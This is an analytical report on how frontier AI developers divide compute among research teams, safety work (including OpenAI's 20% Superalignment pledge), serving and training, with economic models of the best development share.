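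According to Dai, researchers who want more chips often choose short-term questions whose answers could go into the next version of Gemini. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, says that some researchers at top laboratories work on language models even though they are more interested in other topics, because the work brings compute and promotion. He says that refusing it can mean having no chips at all. A laboratory's main model may therefore take up more of its research than the chips allocated to that model suggest.

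Laboratories have a good technical reason to concentrate chips on a few ideas. Researchers need many chips to test a new idea at a large enough scale, as DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, says in The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*. Spreading the same chips over every promising idea could leave every test too small to be informative.

### Requests between budgets

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) gives the best account of what happens when a team runs short of chips. OpenAI reassessed each team's compute budget every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, or extra chips for new projects. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told one team that its requests had been denied, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who decided. OpenAI may have changed this procedure since.

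Requests for computing power at Google could pass through many layers of management. Anna Goldie, a former DeepMind researcher, told Bloomberg that at her own company she no longer has to ask "like 10 layers above me". When she was about to leave, Google offered her more computing power to stay. Some managers could evidently use computing power to keep a valued employee, whether or not the research justified it.

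### Quotas, reviews, queues and prices

A fixed quota lets a team plan its work, a benefit Dai says he also gets from paying for his own computing at a start-up. But it also encourages teams to hold on to chips they aren't using. If ten teams have 100 chips each and keep 70 busy on average, 300 chips are idle, yet no team can run an experiment that needs 200. Teams may also run low-value jobs to avoid losing quota at the next review.

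Central review of proposals avoids some of this waste, because reviewers can reject duplicate projects and give one team enough chips for a large test, but the results depend on the reviewers' judgement. In 2025 Dai noticed that Gemini couldn't tell from photographs who was winning a board game. He concluded that he would never get enough compute at Google to work on the problem, and left to found Elorian, which builds models that reason about images. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on Gemini, thought Google was giving too little compute to post-training and left in 2024 to co-found Reflection AI. Other developers' later spending on reinforcement learning suggests that he was at least partly right.

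These examples are a biased sample because they come from people who left to start companies, and someone whose rejected idea would have failed has less reason to talk to a reporter. Google says its process balances customers' present needs against long-term research. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis cited poor compute allocation and departures from the reinforcement learning teams as reasons to stop counting DeepMind as a frontier laboratory. That verdict looks premature because Google released Gemini 4 Argon two months later, but the criticism of its compute allocation could still be right.

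In a priority queue, scheduling software starts the most important jobs first and fills spare chips with less important ones. This keeps the hardware busy, and a laboratory can change the order quickly. But a project near the bottom may never run if urgent work keeps arriving. A queue also gives every team a reason to describe its work as urgent or essential to the main model.

Google Brain, which Google merged with DeepMind in 2023, gave each researcher credits to spend on chips, at a price that rose and fell with demand. Researchers could pay more to run urgent jobs or save credits by waiting for quiet times. They did not have to persuade a committee that their ideas were good. Goldie says some researchers pooled their credits or used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday.

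Prices work less well for very large projects, at least when everyone starts with a similar number of credits. If 1,000 researchers have equal credits, a job that uses half of the chips requires the credits of 500 people, so researchers will probably run many small projects instead. A laboratory could give the main model's leaders far more credits, but then executives would again be deciding how to divide the chips.

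Some central control is hard to avoid when one run needs a large share of a laboratory's chips. A protected quota for exploratory work could limit the damage if the laboratory's leaders back the wrong idea, but only if they keep to the quota when chips are short.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team was to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised that over the next four years the team would get 20% of "the compute we've secured to date".

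The phrase "secured to date" tied the promise to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, so the team's allocation wouldn't grow with the company. It was unclear whether that compute included chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. One of Kahn's sources said the team also never learned how to spread the 20% over the four years. The promise could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% to 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

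The table shows how much these readings differ. It uses OpenAI's 200 megawatts at the end of 2023 as a rough figure for the compute the company had secured. Including chips on order would raise every number.

| Reading of the promise | Power for the team | Share of OpenAI's capacity, end of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in each year | 40 MW | 20% | 7% | 2% |
| 5% in each year | 10 MW | 5% | 2% | 0.5% |
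| 1–2% for three years, the rest in the fourth | 2–4 MW at first | 1–2% | 0.3–0.7% | 0.1–0.2% |

Even on the most generous of these readings, the team would have had only about 2% of OpenAI's capacity by the end of 2025, which is probably much less than people imagined when they heard "20% of its computing power."

In May 2024, about ten months after the announcement, OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that it had never received close to 20%. It got much less through the ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its flex requests. According to a report that OODA Loop summarises, a team member also said that OpenAI often denied requests for a fraction of the promised compute.

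The only figure for how much compute the team received is second-hand. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a New Yorker investigation that put it at 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute. That matches the early years of the last reading in the table, under which OpenAI had not yet fallen behind when it closed the team. But that reading also requires a very large allocation in the fourth year, when the team would no longer exist to receive it.

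If the 1% to 2% refers to OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2023, it comes to roughly 1,400 to 2,800 H100s, or 55 to 110 per team member. OpenAI also had older chips, so the number of H100-equivalents was probably lower. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but according to one source, the team had to give up more ambitious ideas for lack of compute.

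Kahn's sources disagree about when the team's chip shortage began. Five said that access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its chips. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the start. Both accounts suggest that the company's public promise did little to secure chips for the team, which still had to win its budget each quarter like any other.

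OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. After Leike resigned, Altman and Brockman said the company would put more emphasis on testing models under development. Later in 2024, OpenAI said it was still upholding the 20% commitment, which it now described as covering safety work across the company. The original announcement had introduced the compute and the new team together. A company-wide commitment is easier to satisfy because it could include testing every model before release.

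No developer appears to have published the share of its compute that goes to safety research since then. The cost of a single project is a poor guide to the total. Anthropic's safety experiment with nine agents, for example, used about $18,000 of compute, roughly what the company spent on computing every 15 seconds in the third quarter of 2026. A percentage would be more useful, but only if the developer also said which work it counted as safety research and what total it used to calculate the percentage.

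### Chips per researcher

In 2025, Meta promised to give its Superintelligence Labs the most compute per researcher, partly to attract recruits. Zuckerberg said it would help in "attracting the best people" as well as in doing the work, AI News reports. SemiAnalysis thought in July 2025 that Meta was going from few chips per researcher to many, and that the growth in its training compute would rival OpenAI's.

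The promise is hard to check because, as Epoch AI points out, nobody outside Meta knows whom it counts as a researcher. Meta's AI division had several thousand employees in mid-2025, according to DIGITIMES. Meta's finance chief said that TBD Lab, the group within the division that develops the next frontier models, had only "a few dozen" researchers and engineers (Reuters, *Meta's TBD Lab research unit has 'a few dozen' researchers and engineers*, 2025). OpenAI had more than 3,000 employees in November 2025, according to The Information.

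The table combines these headcounts with Epoch AI's central estimates of each company's chips at the end of 2025. In the table, "several thousand" means 2,000 to 5,000 and "a few dozen" means 24 to 60. TBD Lab's share of the division's chips (half) and OpenAI's number of researchers (1,000) are assumptions.

| Group | People | H100-equivalents | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's whole AI division | 2,000–5,000 | 1.0 million | 200–500 |
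| TBD Lab, with half of the division's chips | 24–60 | 500,000 | 8,300–21,000 |
| All OpenAI staff | 3,000 | 1.74 million | 580 |
| OpenAI's researchers, with development chips only | 1,000 | 900,000 | 900 |

Uncertainty about the number of chips widens the range for Meta's whole division to 120 to 820 chips per person. The choice of headcount matters far more, changing Meta's figure by a factor of 17 or more. OpenAI has more chips per person than Meta's whole division but far fewer than TBD Lab.

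A fairer comparison would count only researchers and development chips at both companies. With half of the Superintelligence Labs' chips used for development, Meta would exceed OpenAI's 900 per researcher only if it had fewer than about 560 researchers. With 80% used for development, the limit would be about 890. Zuckerberg's promise could therefore have been true at the end of 2025 if Meta had a few hundred researchers, but probably not if it had thousands.

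At $2 an hour, 900 H100-equivalents cost nearly $16 million a year, so access to chips can be worth more than a researcher's salary. What any one person can use may differ greatly from the average, because the main training run may occupy most of the chips. Someone with an unpopular idea may do better at a much smaller company. Goldie's start-up, Ricursive Intelligence, raised $335 million, and she says it has about as much computing power as Google offered her to stay.

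## Moving chips between serving and training

A research team that runs short of chips might borrow some from serving, where many are idle at night. Borrowed chips work well for small experiments and reinforcement learning attempts, but usually not for a large pretraining run, which needs thousands of closely connected chips for months. DeepSeek moves machines from serving to research every night, and its figures for one day in 2025 imply that this freed at most 9,840 chip-hours, or 18% of what its serving machines could have supplied.

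### What each job needs

In a large pretraining run, the chips share the work of each step and must exchange results before they can continue, so one slow link can hold up every chip. Many frontier models send each token through only a few of their many specialised parts, and training them requires an exchange at every layer. NVIDIA, which sells hardware for these exchanges, says that small delays add up until adding chips no longer speeds up the run.

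Serving runs on many separate groups of chips, each with its own copy of the model, so the groups hardly need to communicate. But each group needs a lot of memory for customers' conversations. In an example from *MOLT* (2026), the stored results for those conversations needed twice the memory one chip had left after loading the model. Serving must also be quick. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese technology company Ant Group, uses a strict standard that requires at least half of short requests to get their first token within two seconds.

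Uneven demand forces operators to keep spare capacity. *MOLT* reports weekly peaks of 1.7, 3.0 and 4.1 times the average load for three services. Operators add machines as demand rises, but that takes minutes, and a burst of requests can arrive within seconds. In *ROSE*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replayed a day of real requests on eight chips and found that only 19% of the chips' processing units were busy on average.

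Reinforcement learning needs both kinds of set-up. Generating attempts is like serving, except that no customer is waiting, while updating the model is like pretraining. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLBoost* that scattered spare chips are suitable for generating attempts because each group can work alone. If a borrowed chip is taken back, the job loses one attempt during generation but may lose a whole step during an update, as Gholipour et al. note. Small experiments need a few connected chips for some hours, so they often fit on one or two machines.

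| Chips | New job | Difficulty of the move |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Serving | Easy, but the training run has to stop |
| Serving chips | Attempts, synthetic data | Easy, even for a few minutes |
| Serving chips | Small experiments | Possible when whole machines are free for hours |
| Serving chips at scattered sites | Large pretraining run | Costly, because the links are slow |
| Inference-only chips | Pretraining or model updates | Impossible or impractical |
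| Chips that a cloud partner controls | Anything the developer chooses | Impossible without the partner's consent |

### A day at DeepSeek

DeepSeek published its serving figures for the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces them. DeepSeek used all the machines for serving during the busy daytime hours and moved some to research and training at night. Serving occupied 278 machines at its peak and 226.75 on average, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips. The difference gives the chip-hours freed:

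(278 − 226.75) × 8 × 24 = 9,840 chip-hours

At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, this time was worth $19,680. It equals 410 chips on loan for 24 hours, although the loans were concentrated at night. If they all fell within eight hours, an average of 1,230 chips were on loan during those hours.

The 9,840 is an upper limit, since some machines may have been idle or switching between jobs. Night-time discounts also leave fewer chips for research, because they attract customers to the quiet hours. DeepSeek introduced discounts of up to 75%, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*.

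At this rate, DeepSeek would free about 2.8 million chip-hours in 283 days, as many as it used to train DeepSeek-V3. But it couldn't have trained V3 this way. That run used 2,048 H800s at once, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). The serving machines had only 2,224 at their peak, so almost nobody could have used DeepSeek's products during the run.

The daily cycle was larger at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in 2020. *Aryl* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a group of about 4,000 inference chips there, with nearly 95% in use at the busiest times and about 65% on average. The chips needed at the peak were therefore idle for about 28,800 chip-hours a day, or 32% of the time. A developer with customers in every time zone would probably have a flatter cycle than either company.

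### Lending machines and saving a run

Li and colleagues designed software that lends whole machines from serving to training. The serving side forecasts its traffic and offers the machines it won't need. The software gives them mainly to training jobs that can run on a varying number of chips. When traffic rises, it takes the extra chips back from those jobs, which continue more slowly. If serving needs still more machines, the software stops some jobs, choosing machines so as to interrupt as few jobs as possible.

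A stopped job loses the work it has done since it last saved its state. Suppose a job on 1,000 borrowed chips saves every 30 minutes and takes 10 minutes to restart. An unexpected stop wastes 15 minutes of work on average and 10 minutes of restarting, or about 417 chip-hours. That is 7% of the chip time in a six-hour loan and 42% in a one-hour loan. With a warning, the job can save just before it stops and lose little more than the restart time.

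DeepSeek's scheduler can interrupt any job, so its reinforcement learning software records each token as the model writes it. An interrupted attempt can then continue from its last token, as *DeepSeek-V4* explains. Starting again would waste compute and bias the training toward short attempts, which are more likely to finish before an interruption.

An agent's attempt is harder to save because it includes files, installed programs and running services. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how DeepSeek keeps all of this on separate machines with ordinary processors, so the agent's working environment survives when a training job loses its GPUs. When the job resumes, the software reuses the recorded results of finished commands, since running a command twice could change the outcome.

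### Using shorter gaps

A loan of whole machines works best when demand stays low for hours. Shi and colleagues also use gaps of about a minute, in the following steps:

1. When a model has had no requests for a set time, such as 60 seconds, the software moves it off the GPUs in about a second and keeps its parameters in the machine's ordinary memory.
2. It loads a second model, which does less urgent work, onto the free GPUs.
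3. When a customer sends a request to the first model, the software stops giving the second model new work and saves its unfinished answers.
4. It removes the second model and restores the first, which takes about four seconds for a large model.
5. At the next gap, the second model continues its saved answers.

The amount of chip time that can be lent out depends heavily on how quickly the chips can return to serving. In a week of records from 1,100 chips, this method could have lent out 38% of the chip time with a five-second return, but less than 8% if restoring a model took four minutes, as a normal start does. Both figures are upper limits because they assume the second model always has work and ignore how the free chips are scattered. The study also selected services with few requests, so a popular chatbot would leave far fewer gaps.

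The Chinese internet company Tencent runs customer requests and background work on the same chips. *Valve* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that pauses the background work within a thousandth of a second when a customer's request arrives. The software resumes that work only after the customer's job has been inactive for longer than the usual pause between two tokens, so each request interrupts the background work at most once. The background work is inference, such as processing documents or preparing training data, so only part of the chip time gained goes to development.

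Gao and colleagues use serving chips to run reinforcement learning attempts. Their software keeps the customers' model and the model in training loaded together. It sends attempts to the serving chips when the training job's own chips are full, and holds them back if customers' waiting times approach a limit. They also tried switching whole chips back and forth, but reloading the models made customers wait more than twice the limit.

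In Wu and colleagues' system, a cloud company can take back the extra chips at any time. The training job's own chips begin the attempts, then pass unfinished ones to the extra chips and start updating the model. If the company takes back an extra chip, another continues from the tokens already written.

| System | Where tested | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Simulation with 7,704 chips | Average job finished a third sooner; chip use up by as much as 26.9% |
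| Liu and colleagues | 8,054 chips in daily use | Utilisation up 34.6%, saving 2,170 chips; customers waited less than 5% longer for the first token |
| Gao and colleagues | 16–48 training chips and 16–64 serving chips | Training throughput 1.3 to 3.3 times as high |
| Wu and colleagues | Rented H100s | Throughput 1.51 to 1.97 times as high; 28–49% more training per dollar |

Tencent's result is the best evidence that lending chips works at scale, because it comes from thousands of chips serving real customers. The two reinforcement learning results come from models with at most 32 billion parameters. Much of their throughput gain comes from using more chips than the systems they were compared with, so the gain per dollar, which includes the cost of the extra chips, is more informative.

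Developers can also reduce idle time within a single reinforcement learning job. In *TIDE* (2026), the last unfinished attempts move onto fewer chips, so the other chips can start updating the model before generation ends. This speeds up development without taking chips from serving.

### Training across several sites

Spare serving chips are often in a different data centre from the training job. For reinforcement learning, the main difficulty is sending those chips the updated model after each step. Gao and colleagues found that more than 95% of the parameters usually stay the same, so their software sends only the changes. Updating a model with 32 billion parameters took 21 seconds over a link of 200 gigabits a second. Over a link of one gigabit a second, it took 89 seconds, compared with 584 seconds without this method.

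Pretraining across sites is harder because the chips have to combine their results at every step. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, those results come to two terabytes, which take 80 seconds to send at 200 gigabits a second. If a step takes 20 seconds of computing, the chips would be idle most of the time. Developers can build much faster links between sites or combine the results less often, but the second option changes how the model learns and may make the model worse.

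### What keeps a chip in one job

Some chips are designed only for inference, such as Jalapeño, which OpenAI developed with Broadcom. OpenAI plans to deploy it at gigawatt scale, a large addition to the 1.9 gigawatts of capacity it had at the end of 2025. That many inference chips would commit OpenAI to doing a lot of inference for years, but not necessarily for customers. The chips could also generate attempts and synthetic data for training, or run agents for OpenAI's staff. Counting every inference chip as serving compute could therefore underestimate the compute used for development.

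With the right software, a developer can more easily move work between different makers' chips. Anthropic's software decides which work runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs. According to Forlini, Anthropic says the software took years of investment, lowers its costs and makes it less dependent on any one supplier. If Anthropic needs Nvidia chips for an experiment, for example, it could move some serving to TPUs. But the software can't give a scattered group of chips the fast connections that pretraining needs.

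Contracts also limit which chips a developer can move. If a customer has paid for reserved capacity, the developer has to keep it ready even when the customer sends few requests. A developer also can't reassign machines that a cloud partner runs for the partner's own customers. SpaceXAI can't use the Colossus chips that SpaceX rents to Anthropic until that contract ends. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own compute needs ahead of Anthropic's.

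A product launch can move chips in the other direction, from research to serving. There are no public figures for how many chips a launch has taken from research, but the effect could be large for researchers and still barely change the yearly split. Suppose a developer has 100 chips, half for development and half for serving, and a launch raises the need for serving chips by a fifth for four weeks. If all ten extra chips come from development, researchers lose a fifth of their compute for those weeks, but development's share for the year falls only from 50% to 49.2%.

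The developer would probably stop small experiments and attempts first, because they are easiest to pause. It could also rent more chips, as OpenAI did in 2025, which would avoid cutting research but increase spending on serving.

### Lasting and temporary parts of a split

Suppose DeepSeek had another 278 machines that it used only for development. Development would have had 50% of all the machines at the busiest hour of the day, but up to 59% over the whole day because of the machines it borrowed at night. If the accounts charged each machine to the department that normally ran it, they would still show development at 50%.

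Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 840,000 H100-equivalents for serving at the end of 2025. If OpenAI could use 18% of these chips' time for development, as DeepSeek could, it would gain the equivalent of about 155,000 H100s working full time, or 9% of its fleet. The real figure may be lower because OpenAI's users are spread around the world.

A developer's reserve of chips for peak demand, its connected training clusters, its inference-only chips and its long contracts have a lasting effect on how it splits compute. Lending serving chips to training at night changes the split only temporarily, as do the weeks after a launch. A full-year total averages out most temporary changes, whereas a figure for a single date may be taken during one. But even a yearly total can count time lent to training as serving. When customers' requests and training attempts share a chip, as in Gao and colleagues'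 system, dividing the cost correctly requires a record of how long each job ran.

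## Deciding how much to spend on development and how much on serving

A developer that can move its chips freely still has to decide how many to give each use. In a simple economic model, the best share for development is between a fifth and a half of compute under moderate assumptions, and higher when income is growing fast. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects the share to settle around half in a mature industry. Others expect it to fall as models become easier to copy or progress slows.

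### A simple model

Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of compute, C, and spends R of it on development. The rest serves customers, who pay more for each unit of serving when the model is better. If the value of a unit grows as R to the power *a*, then:

income ∝ (C − R) × R^*a*

The exponent *a* measures how strongly development raises the value of each unit served. Epoch AI uses the same functional form for the output of AI systems. Twice as many copies of a model do twice as much work, and more training makes each copy more productive.

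Moving one small unit of compute from serving to development cuts the amount served by a proportion 1/(C − R) and raises the value of what remains by a proportion *a*/R. Income is highest when the two are equal:

*a*/R = 1/(C − R), so R = *a* × (C − R), and R/C = *a*/(1 + *a*)

The best share depends only on *a*, so it is the same for large and small developers.

| *a* | Gain in value per unit from doubling development | Best development share | Income at a 50% share, compared with the best |
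|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 33% | 92% |
| 0.25 | 19% | 20% | 79% |

A developer loses little income if the share of compute it spends on development is close to the best one. If *a* is 0.5, the best share is a third, and a developer that spends half instead loses only 8% of its income.

### What the model leaves out

Development takes time to pay off. Suppose this year's development raises only next year's income, which will be *k* times this year's. The best ratio of development to serving is then *a* × *k* instead of *a*. If *a* is 0.5 and income triples each year, the ratio is 1.5 and development should get 60% of compute. If income stops growing, development's best share drops to 33%, even though development is as productive as before.

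A short lead over rivals has the opposite effect. If a better model earns extra income for only four months of the next year, *k* is a third as large, which cancels out the tripling. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development, including salaries, in the four months before it launched GPT-5, then made about $2 billion of gross profit in the four months that GPT-5 was its flagship model. OpenAI didn't necessarily spend too much, because some of the work will improve later models.

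Rivals can shorten a lead by copying. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) assumes in its scenario that a "good-enough" model costs $40 million to train in 2026, using open models and the output of better ones, while a frontier run costs $1.5 billion. If these figures are roughly right, customers who don't need the best model have little reason to pay for the leader's research. But competition can also raise the share spent on development, since a company that stops improving its model may lose the customers it already has.

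The model also assumes that customers will buy everything the developer can serve at the same price. In practice, developers buy compute before they know the demand. If demand falls short, they may as well use the chips for research, since they have already paid for them. But buying far too many chips is dangerous. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei thinks even a slight miscalculation could ruin Anthropic.

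Finally, investors can pay for development that income doesn't cover. Sam Altman said in a December 2025 interview, quoted by Search Engine Journal, that OpenAI would be profitable "way, way earlier" if it weren't increasing its training costs so much. Sevilla and colleagues compare this with Uber, which built up a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year. If investors reward progress itself, a developer has reason to spend more on development than would maximise its income.

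### The case for a large, steady share

Amodei made his argument on 13 February 2026 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He imagined a company that spends $100 billion a year on compute, half on training and half on serving. Serving brings in $150 billion of revenue, so the company makes a $50 billion profit. He stressed that the numbers were illustrative.

If compute is the only cost, such a company is profitable whenever its gross margin is higher than the share of compute it spends on training. In Amodei's example, the margin is 67% and the training share is 50%. If the company spent 70% on training at the same margin, the remaining $30 billion spent on serving would bring in $90 billion in revenue, and the company would lose $10 billion.

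Amodei thinks companies will stop well short of that because the returns to training diminish. Going from 50% to 70% makes the training budget only 1.4 times as large. He says models improve with the logarithm of compute, so the extra $20 billion may do more good if spent on serving or on hiring better engineers. He also says a company that served nobody would have no revenue and couldn't raise money for next year's compute, while one that stopped training would fall behind and lose its customers. Training's share should therefore be nowhere near 5% or 95%, and he uses 50% as a round number.

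He expects profits to last because only three or four companies will be able to afford to compete. Economists call this outcome a Cournot equilibrium, in which a few firms each decide how much to produce and prices stay above cost.

Diminishing returns explain why development's share should be less than 100%, but they don't guarantee that it will be large or steady. Suppose the value of each unit served grows with the logarithm of R/R₀, where R₀ is the smallest development budget that produces a model anyone would pay for. Then *a* is 1/ln(R/R₀), which shrinks as R grows. The best development share is 30% when R is ten times R₀, 18% at a hundred times and 13% at a thousand times.

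For the share to stay constant, each doubling of development spending has to raise the value of serving by the same percentage. This could happen if capability grows with the logarithm of compute and customers' willingness to pay grows exponentially with capability. Altman went further in a 2025 blog post, claiming that the value of steadily increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, object that this isn't well defined. Patel told Amodei that returns could diminish and still be very high if the product is a genius. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much customers will pay for better models, rather than how models improve with compute.

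### The case for a falling share

Patel mainly objected that a developer's margin depends on how much better its model is than the alternative, so Amodei's profitable equilibrium would need progress to continue forever. Patel added that few technologies spread as fast as new AI algorithms, which makes a lead hard to keep. Amodei replied that cloud computing has only a few providers, and they make money even though their products differ less than AI models do. He conceded that the barrier to entry could disappear if AI models learned to build other models by themselves.

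Altman expects inference to become a larger part of OpenAI's compute fleet as revenue grows, until it "eventually subsumes the training expense". That would require serving to grow faster than training for years, but he described OpenAI's present strategy as investing very aggressively in training.

Hao and Merrill studied how slower progress would affect training budgets. In their economic model, a company with a monopoly chooses the size of its AI model, the amount of training data and the number of tokens to sell. Customers pay more for a better AI model, but the company has to lower its price to sell more tokens. The most profitable training budget can grow at most 7.6-fold a year if willingness to pay rises in proportion to quality, and 4.1-fold if it rises with the logarithm of quality.

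They compare these limits with actual training compute, which has been growing fivefold a year, and conclude that such growth is profitable only if customers value further gains in quality almost as much as earlier ones. However, the fivefold growth is in operations, whereas the limits are in dollars. Hao and Merrill put the growth in operations per dollar at 1.37-fold a year, so spending grew only about 3.6-fold, which is within both limits.

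Their warning about stalled hardware is stronger. If operations stopped getting cheaper, the limits would fall to 4.7-fold and 3-fold, while fivefold growth in training compute would require fivefold growth in spending. A shortage of training data would also lower the best budget, because a company with no more data would pay less for the same run as chips improved. Their model leaves out competition and the possibility that better models speed up research, either of which could justify spending more.

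In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Gan models an extreme version of development's falling share of compute. A developer spends 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers until its AI surpasses the top human experts. Capability research then becomes unnecessary, and if all of the developer's chips can serve customers, development's share drops from 55% to 5%. But Gan assumes that progress has an end point, and a developer with competitors might never decide that it had reached one.

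Slower growth alone may lower the development share. Amodei expects AI to raise economic growth to 10% or 20% a year, far below the current tripling of compute, so the expansion must eventually level off. If *a* is 0.5, the best development share would fall from 60% when income triples each year to about 37% when income grows by 15% a year. To keep the share at half with 15% growth, *a* would have to be about 0.87.

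### Training one model for longer

Developers face a similar choice with each model. In 2022 DeepMind researchers worked out how to get the best model from a given training budget. Their result, known as the Chinchilla rule after the model they trained with it, calls for about 20 training tokens per parameter. The rule doesn't account for the compute used in serving. A smaller model can reach the same quality if it trains on more data, and it then uses less compute for every token it serves.

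Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, included serving in the calculation. They fix the quality of the model, then look for the combination of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) that minimises total operations over the model's lifetime, where S is the number of tokens served:

total operations = 6 × N × D + 2 × N × S

In one example, a developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects to serve about 10 trillion tokens. It should instead train a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data. Training then takes 29% more operations and serving takes 55% fewer, which reduces the total by 28%. These percentages imply that training's share of the total rises from about 32% to 57%.

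The answer changes when costs are measured in dollars instead of operations, because utilisation is lower in serving than in training. Sardana and colleagues give the example of a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that serves 2 trillion tokens. It needs only 1.3% more operations than the design that minimises operations for that demand, but it costs 36% more than the cheapest design.

Sardana and colleagues trained 47 small models to check whether quality keeps improving with longer training. It was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, their longest run, though more slowly than formulas based on shorter runs predict. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on almost 2,000 tokens per parameter. But the developer has to guess demand before training starts, and if few people use the model, the extra training is wasted.

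*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to models that make several attempts at each question. A 7-billion-parameter model can make ten attempts with the compute a 70-billion-parameter model uses for one, so the best model is even smaller and trained for even longer. The paper's experiments used only models with fewer than a billion parameters. They also counted a question as solved if any attempt was right, but a customer benefits only if something can pick out the right attempt.

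Reinforcement learning is another reason to prefer small models, because it involves so much inference. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, argued in a lecture for Patel that it may lead developers to train models 100 times beyond the Chinchilla optimum.

### From one model to a whole budget

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* uses this kind of trade to explain why spending on training and inference should be similar. Suppose a developer spends 1 unit on training and 100 on inference, and ten times more training would cut inference tenfold. Spending 10 units on each would then give the same results for 20 units instead of 101, which is the lowest possible total at that exchange rate.

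More generally, if multiplying training compute by 10^β cuts inference compute by a factor of 10^α, training should get α/(α + β) of the total. This is the earlier formula with *a* = α/β. The table applies it to the techniques Epoch AI lists and to two estimates from later work.

| Trade | Factor in training | Equivalent factor in inference | Implied *a* | Best training share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
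| Longer training of a smaller model | 16 | 5 | 0.58 | 37% |
| Pruning (removing parameters) | 10 | 10 | 1 | 50% |
| Repeated attempts, expensive to check | 10 | 28 | 1.45 | 59% |
| Repeated attempts, cheap to check | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 67% |
| PhD-level science test | 10 | 25 | 1.4 | 58% |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,000 | 100 | 0.5 | 33% |

The science-test figures come from MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, which measures inference in tokens. If the model with less training is also about a third of the size, as the Chinchilla rule suggests, each of its tokens takes less compute and the best training share is about 47%.

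The reinforcement learning figures come from Toby Ord, who argues that this training helps mainly by teaching models to use longer answers, so developers have to keep paying to generate them. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly and that the data on reinforcement learning are limited.

All six estimates put training at between a third and two thirds of the total. For training and inference to differ tenfold, *a* would have to be below 0.1 or above 10. But each technique for trading training compute against inference compute works only over a limited range. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation that uses an *a* of 1 to 2, puts the limit at a few orders of magnitude, even when developers combine techniques. A developer that has made all the worthwhile trades could therefore still spend most of its compute budget on serving.

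### Comparing the models with actual splits

If we assume that developers chose the best share, we can calculate *a* from the observed splits. With steady income, *a* is development compute divided by serving compute. If developers expected income to triple, *a* is a third of that ratio. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, and the wider range for OpenAI.

| Developer, 2025 | Development share | Implied *a*, steady income | Implied *a*, income expected to triple |
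|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50–65% | 1.0–1.9 | 0.3–0.6 |
| Anthropic | 60% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| MiniMax | 79% | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| Z.ai | 95% | 20 | 6.8 |

The values for OpenAI and Anthropic are plausible, but the model clearly fails for Z.ai. An *a* of 20 would mean that doubling development spending made each unit served about a million times as valuable. Z.ai had few sales and was spending investors' money in the hope of increasing them.

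The agreement for OpenAI and Anthropic is weak evidence because nobody has measured *a* separately. Values from 0.5 to 2 allow any share from 33% to 67%, and assumptions about growth widen the range further. *GATE* shows how much the assumptions matter, because it put 90% of compute into training in 2024, whereas *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which reports that figure, used an estimate of 40%. Amodei's round number isn't an independent prediction either, since he already knew Anthropic's split.

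The trade-off estimates also leave out spending on experiments. The estimate for 2024 puts OpenAI's spending at about $480 million on final training runs and at least $1.8 billion on serving. Final training runs were therefore at most 21% of the two combined, well below the range in the trade-off table.

Amodei's explanation of how unexpected demand affects profit is easier to test. He told Patel that a developer makes a profit when it has underestimated demand, because customers then take compute that would have gone to research, and that Anthropic could be profitable in 2026 if revenue grew fast enough. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter, when revenue grew much faster than its compute bill, and a loss in the third, when it relied heavily on short-term capacity. Both results fit his explanation of short-term profits, but they would fit it just as well if development's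 share eventually settled at 20%.

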